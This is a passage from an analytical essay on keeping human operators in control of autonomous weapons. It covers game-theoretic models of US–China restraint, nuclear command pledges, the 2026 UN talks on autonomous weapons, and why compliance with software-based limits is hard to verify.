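The number of targets is a better argument for removing operators than their speed. If 100 drones arrive within a minute and each decision takes 15 seconds, a base would need 25 operators deciding without a pause. A base could in principle have that many, but few would keep them on duty for an attack that might never come. Objects that arrive in a group of 100 are also unlikely to be airliners, so approving each target separately might add little safety.

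The claim that rivals will ignore human control is a separate argument, and it justifies removing operators only if the side that keeps them is worse off as a result. If China's autonomous weapons often hit the wrong targets, copying them would give the United States the same problem.

### Two versions of the same game

A simple game shows what this depends on. The United States and China each decide whether to keep operators in the decision loop or remove them. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

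| | China keeps operators | China removes operators |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps operators | 3, 3 | 0, $t$ |
| US removes operators | $t$, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both sides remove their operators, neither gains an advantage and both face more accidents and faster escalation, so each gets 1 instead of 3. If only one side removes its operators, the other loses to a faster opponent and gets 0. The side that removed them gets $t$, and the value of $t$ determines what kind of game it is.

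If $t$ is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by removing its operators if China keeps them (4 instead of 3) and also if China removes them (1 instead of 0). The same is true for China, so both remove their operators and get 1, although both would get 3 if they kept them. Reassurance would not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by removing its own operators.

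If $t$ is 2, the speed advantage is not worth the added danger. Each side prefers to keep its operators as long as the other does (3 instead of 2), but still wants to remove them if the other removes its own. This is an assurance problem, in which two governments that both want restraint may abandon it out of distrust.

The amount of trust they need can be calculated. If the United States thinks China will keep its operators with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ from keeping its own and $tp + (1-p)$ from removing them. Keeping them is better when

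$$p > \frac{1}{4-t}$$

for any $t$ below 3. With $t$ at 2, the United States needs to be more than 50 per cent confident. At 2.5 it needs to be 67 per cent confident, and at 2.9 it needs 91 per cent. Even when both sides prefer restraint, a tempting speed advantage can therefore make it very fragile.

The argument from speed can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose that $t$ is 2 and each government is 60 per cent confident that the other will keep its operators, so both keep theirs. Chinese officials then read in American doctrine that the United States may need completely autonomous weapons, and their confidence falls to 40 per cent. China now expects 1.2 from keeping its operators and 1.4 from removing them, so it removes them. American officials would take this as proof that they had been right about China.

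### Which version fits the evidence?

American statements about adversaries don't settle the question. In both versions, a government should remove its operators if it expects its rival to do so. The versions differ in what a government would do if it trusted its rival, and governments have little reason to be honest about that. With $t$ at 2, a government that plans to remove its operators gets 2 if its rival keeps its own and 1 if its rival removes them too. It therefore gains from a false promise of restraint if the promise persuades its rival to keep its operators.

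Chinese sources show both an expectation that AI will transform combat and some support for limits on autonomous weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) cites Chen Hanghui, a Chinese military writer who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. At UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and its definition excluded any weapon that operators could still switch off.

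Yet some Chinese experts share the American worry about losing control. Hu's warning against letting uncrewed ships attack freely fits a low $t$, but foreign readers might suspect that it is meant to reassure them. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) is more useful here because it examines Chinese-language articles written mainly for Chinese readers. Bresnick found defence experts who doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for combat and feared that it could cause escalation. These experts do not decide what China buys, but their doubts contradict the claim that America's rivals don't care about human control.

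The argument from speed has also affected Britain, a US ally. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and that in early 2026 the government still said it had no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. In May, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the human when necessary because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

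The official policy has not changed so far. Britain's new government is working with Ukraine and the United States on military AI, and its defence plan sets aside over $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030 (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). But UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard recently told parliament that people must remain involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets. Carns claimed that his position was also consistent with official policy. If both men are right, the term "context-appropriate" is flexible enough for Britain to change its practice without changing its policy.

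American diplomacy fits the prisoner's dilemma somewhat better. A government that wanted only to be sure of its rivals' restraint should welcome a rule that bound everyone, but UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) reports that at UN talks the two countries secured the removal from a draft of a requirement that humans verify targets. Another possible explanation is that the United States expects it would obey such a rule while others broke it, which would leave it with a payoff of 0 in either version.

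Different weapons probably involve different games. Neither version describes close-in missile defence, because a ship that can stop missiles automatically does not make its rival's ship much less safe, and both sides may be better off with such defences. The front in Ukraine is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since a side whose drones survive jamming gains whether or not the enemy's drones do too, and extra escalation matters less in a war already under way.

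Uncrewed fleets in a crisis look more like a problem of mutual assurance, because an accidental attack could start a war neither side wants. The participants in the South China Sea wargame went further and concluded that the United States should keep its safety rules even if China had none. The payoff for being the only side to keep operators would then be more than 1, not 0. Marshal Akhromeev apparently made the same judgement about nuclear retaliation when he rejected Perimeter's automatic trigger without any American promise in return.

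A prisoner's dilemma need not end badly if the two sides face each other year after year. With $t$ at 4, a government that secretly removes its operators gains 1 a year while its rival keeps its own (4 instead of 3). Once the rival notices and does the same, both get 1, so the first government loses 2 a year compared with mutual restraint. If it expects its rival to notice within a year, cheating leaves it worse off if both sides then go without operators for more than six months. If the change stays hidden for six years, that period has to last more than three years. A software update can stay hidden for a long time, so restraint is much harder to maintain for autonomy than it was for battleships.

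## Agreements to keep people in control, and the problem of checking them

Governments have promised to keep people in control of weapons even though rivals cannot inspect each other's software. Their strongest promises cover nuclear weapons, where losing control would do the most damage and few leaders want to delegate the decision to use them anyway.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, which covers actions critical to informing a decision as well as those that carry it out. Their promise would apply to an AI system that assesses warnings for a president, which the Lima statement does not clearly cover. Even the Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have complied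 with the Lima statement, since people had to switch it on and launch its rockets.

Congress declared in the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 that, as a matter of policy, AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is weaker than the ban on AI launch decisions in the Senate committee's 2026 draft because it does not prohibit anything.

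In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control and oversight of these systems. More than 110 states voted in favour, over 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. A government could vote against the resolution without wanting AI to launch its missiles, because these systems also include early warning and intelligence processing, where AI might reduce errors. Nuclear powers also have little reason to let other states define adequate oversight for them.

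### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on other weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the experts could draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. They met for 30 days over three years and adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026.

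An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the "context-appropriate human involvement" in Britain's own policy. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it makes by itself. They should also be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to disable itself.

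Some of these limits would help contain escalation. A cap on the number of attacks, for example, would work like the built-in pause discussed earlier. But the draft is mainly about protecting civilians in war, and it contains no rules for how a state should operate uncrewed boats near a rival's ships before fighting starts.

The final text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, as the chair recorded at a United Nations meeting shortly before the text was adopted. The chair also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that people have chosen and attacking a category of targets from which the weapon selects. A drone sent to attack any tank in an area is therefore covered, while an FPV drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked probably isn't.

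Several safeguards disappeared during drafting. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The July draft still required traceability, meaning that investigators could reconstruct how a weapon had operated, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version did not. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

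### Who wants a treaty, and who does not

The number of states calling the draft a good enough basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. During the Review Conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, but states that hope the instrument will be voluntary can support that call more easily than they can support binding rules.

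Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The main opponents were the United States, Russia and Israel. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that they held up the talks mainly because they did not want a binding result. A Geneva funder of campaign work, quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), adds India.

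Russia, India, the United States and China stated different positions at a September planning meeting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to control its own. India wanted more time, and warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring the different threats that countries face. The United States wanted more detailed work on how existing law applies, and wanted governments to share their practices voluntarily. China asked only for a mandate everyone could accept.

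Verification hardly features in these arguments, although fear of secret cheating would be a reasonable ground for refusing a binding rule. But Turkey, which also opposes one, stated for the record that nobody should read the text as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without that access, a treaty would be very hard to verify.

### What the Review Conference decided

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but the proposal failed to win consensus. On 21 November 2026, the conference instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

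Press reports disagree about whether the outcome counts as opening negotiations. ABC Color says it does, while Khaama Press says the countries failed to agree to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The experts must now write an instrument rather than just its elements, but any one of the 128 members can still reject a binding treaty in 2028.

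The treaty's supporters could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus. Governments frustrated by that rule did this in the 1990s and 2000s to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage sales and embarrass users, but it would do little about a crisis between states that had not signed. South Africa wants negotiations but cautioned against moving them outside the convention, for fear of deepening the divisions.

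### Why compliance is hard to check

Suppose a drone shows its operator a target and waits for approval. A line in its software makes it wait. If a technician deletes that line, or changes it so that silence counts as approval, the same drone with the same camera and warhead will attack by itself. One software update can make this change on thousands of drones, and another can reverse it before an inspector arrives.

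Inspectors usually deal with large numbers by sampling. If a state has removed the approval step from 5 per cent of its drones, an inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Inspecting a sample of drones can reveal a violation only if it exists on the day of the inspection. If the state sends out the prohibited software update a week later, the inspection can't detect it, however many drones are in the sample.

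The experts did not solve the problem of checking compliance. France and the United States both said in September that the group had not agreed on the review of modified weapons. Even if it had, each state would still review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents under the 2025 draft. Letting a rival read the software would be risky, because an enemy who knows how a drone recognises tanks can build better decoys.

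Watching a weapon in use also does not show whether a person approved the attack, because the target explodes in the same way in both cases. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far people were involved. The Russian Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia were an exception. They had no antennas for contact with an operator, so nobody could have approved their final choice of target. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce against crude drones that cannot have an operator than against sophisticated ones that can work with or without one.

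Under the experts' definition, a drone that can select its own targets counts as autonomous even if its owner says that an operator always approves its attacks. But a cheap camera drone might gain that ability from its next update. If the definition covers only what a drone can do today, a state can avoid it by waiting until just before a war to install the update. Extending the definition to what a drone could do after an update would prevent this, but it would also take in a large share of the world's drones.

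### Ships and missiles could be counted

Earlier agreements worked best when they limited something a rival could see.

| Agreement | What it limited | How rivals checked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage and size of battleships and aircraft carriers | Official notices and observation of shipyards | The number of cruisers |
| US–Soviet interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads per missile |
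| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and a factory in each country | Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year | Short-range nuclear weapons |

The Washington treaty largely halted battleship building for more than a decade without any inspections. The competition moved to cruisers, which another treaty limited in 1930. Similarly, the 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile, which affected crisis stability as described earlier. An agreement to limit the number of drones could likewise shift the competition to software.

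Japan had used up its treaty allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so in the 1930s it built the Mogami class with guns of about 6 inches but secretly designed the ships to take the larger ones. It swapped the guns after the treaties lapsed. Updating a drone to remove the human approval step would be similar, except that the ships had to spend months in a dockyard, where others might notice the change.

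The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty broke down over a missile's range, which nobody could see from outside. The United States accused Russia of testing the missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit. Russia said its range was 480 kilometres and in 2019 displayed its launch container, which did not prove how far the missile could fly. The United States withdrew that year. Autonomy is even harder to observe than range, because radar can at least track a missile during a flight test.

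### Records of human approval

A weapon could record each target it detects, who approved the attack and when. To make the record hard to forge, software can calculate a short code from each entry and include it in the next one. If anyone later alters an entry, its code will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A state could deposit the latest code with a neutral party every day without revealing what the record contains. After an incident, the state could open the record and show that it still matched the deposited codes.

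An attack drone destroys itself, so the record would have to be kept at the control station or sent from the drone by radio. The record could also expose careless approval, for example if an operator approved 300 targets in an hour and so had at most 12 seconds for each on average.

A state could evade an agreement that relies on records of operators' decisions by having software enter approvals in an operator's name, producing a perfect record of decisions nobody made. It could also keep some drones that record nothing. Even an honest record proves only that someone pressed a button, and the Patriot crews that mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 would have had flawless records.

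Records are therefore a poor way to prove that a whole force complies, but they could be useful after a single accident. If the United States had deposited codes before the strike on Minab, it could now show what planners had seen without anyone suspecting that it had written the evidence afterwards. Doing so would still require it to reveal how it chooses targets. A state can always refuse on those grounds, so its refusal would not prove guilt.

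### Inspecting command posts and limiting weapons

Inspectors could instead look for human operators by counting control stations, checking staffing and watching crews practise. If a base expects to stop 100 drones a minute but has only five operators, they cannot be approving each shot separately. These checks rely on physical facts that a software update does not change.

But a state could stage the exercise for inspectors and switch off the approval step when they leave. It could also show them a fully staffed centre and run the real operation elsewhere. Drone crews in Ukraine work from basements with portable equipment, so inspectors could never be sure they had found every post. The method would work best at large fixed sites, but the most important of these are nuclear command bunkers, which no government is likely to open to a rival.

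Inspectors could verify limits on the number of weapons without examining software. States could cap all uncrewed warships above a certain length, whether a person or software controls them. Satellites could count the ships in port, much as attachés once counted battleships, and a state that cheated would have trouble hiding many of them. But the cap would also restrict vessels that have a human operator for every shot. A cap on small drones would be harder to verify. Ukraine and Russia make them by the million, a shed can hold hundreds, and a factory can switch from civilian models to military ones.

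Limits on target types are hard to verify by inspection, but breaches are easier to identify after an attack. If a treaty allowed autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, an attack on a petrol station would be an obvious breach if investigators could show that software had chosen the target. A state that cheated would say that a person had chosen it, or that the weapon had malfunctioned. Hardware can sometimes support such a limit. A rule that allowed automatic fire only from short-range guns like the Phalanx would depend less on trust, because such guns cannot reach distant targets whatever their software does. The rule would still permit automatic fire where speed matters most.

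### Hotlines and rules for encounters

Some measures reduce danger without requiring proof of who controls a weapon. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar line for incidents with autonomous weapons would let a government tell its rival at once that an attack was a mistake and that it was recalling the weapons involved.

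A government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message to gain time. The other side can test only the second half of the message, by watching whether the attack stops. The line is also useless if nobody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the balloon had no crew and nobody had died. A call also takes minutes, so it cannot interrupt an exchange that is over in seconds, though it can stop the exchange from resuming.

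Rules for encounters could prevent the exchange from starting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Their navies met every year to review complaints. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Uncrewed craft might have to broadcast that they are uncrewed, give a frequency on which a person will answer, and stay a fixed distance from foreign ships.

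Distance gives the operator time. A missile travelling at 800 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in nine seconds and 20 kilometres in 90 seconds. If fleets stay 20 kilometres apart, each can wait for a person to confirm an attack, which removes part of the pressure in Altmann and Sauer's scenario. Rivals that claim the same waters may refuse to stay that far apart, because doing so could look like giving up the claim.

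Each side can check compliance with these rules using its own radar, without access to the other's software. A side that cheats could blame each violation on a malfunction, but this excuse becomes less believable as violations accumulate. If 1 per cent of encounters went wrong by accident, the chance of five or more violations in 100 encounters would be about 0.3 per cent. Neither side can tell from past compliance how the other's craft will behave once a war begins, because a boat that has kept its distance for years may carry instructions to attack on a signal.

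### Do unverified pledges help?

The sceptics' best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States had already given up its own. The sceptics argue that an unverified promise to keep operators in control would bind only governments that take law seriously, or whose journalists and courts would expose a violation.

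A promise to keep people in control can still change how the government that makes it operates. Officers write procedures and train crews to follow them, engineers build a human approval step into the weapon, and anyone who wants to remove that step has to ask for permission. A secret order to remove it would require many people to keep quiet, which is much harder to achieve in some countries than in others.

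A pledge to keep human operators reassures a rival more when governments that plan to break it are less likely to make it. In the two-by-two game discussed earlier, with a modest speed advantage, a government keeps its operators if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too. Suppose its confidence starts at 45 per cent, and every government that intends to keep its operators makes the pledge. If half of those that intend to remove them also make it, hearing the pledge raises confidence to 62 per cent, which is enough. If nine in ten do, confidence rises only to 48 per cent, which is still below the threshold.

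The nuclear pledges are easier to believe because leaders already want to make a decision as important as a nuclear launch themselves, rather than leave it to software. The pledges may still help an official argue against a future proposal for automatic launch. Pledges about battlefield drones are harder to believe because jamming can cut the link to the operator, which gives an advantage to the side that removes the operator first. A promise about drones deserves more trust if it comes with a rule that rivals can see being followed, such as keeping uncrewed boats 20 kilometres from each other's ships.
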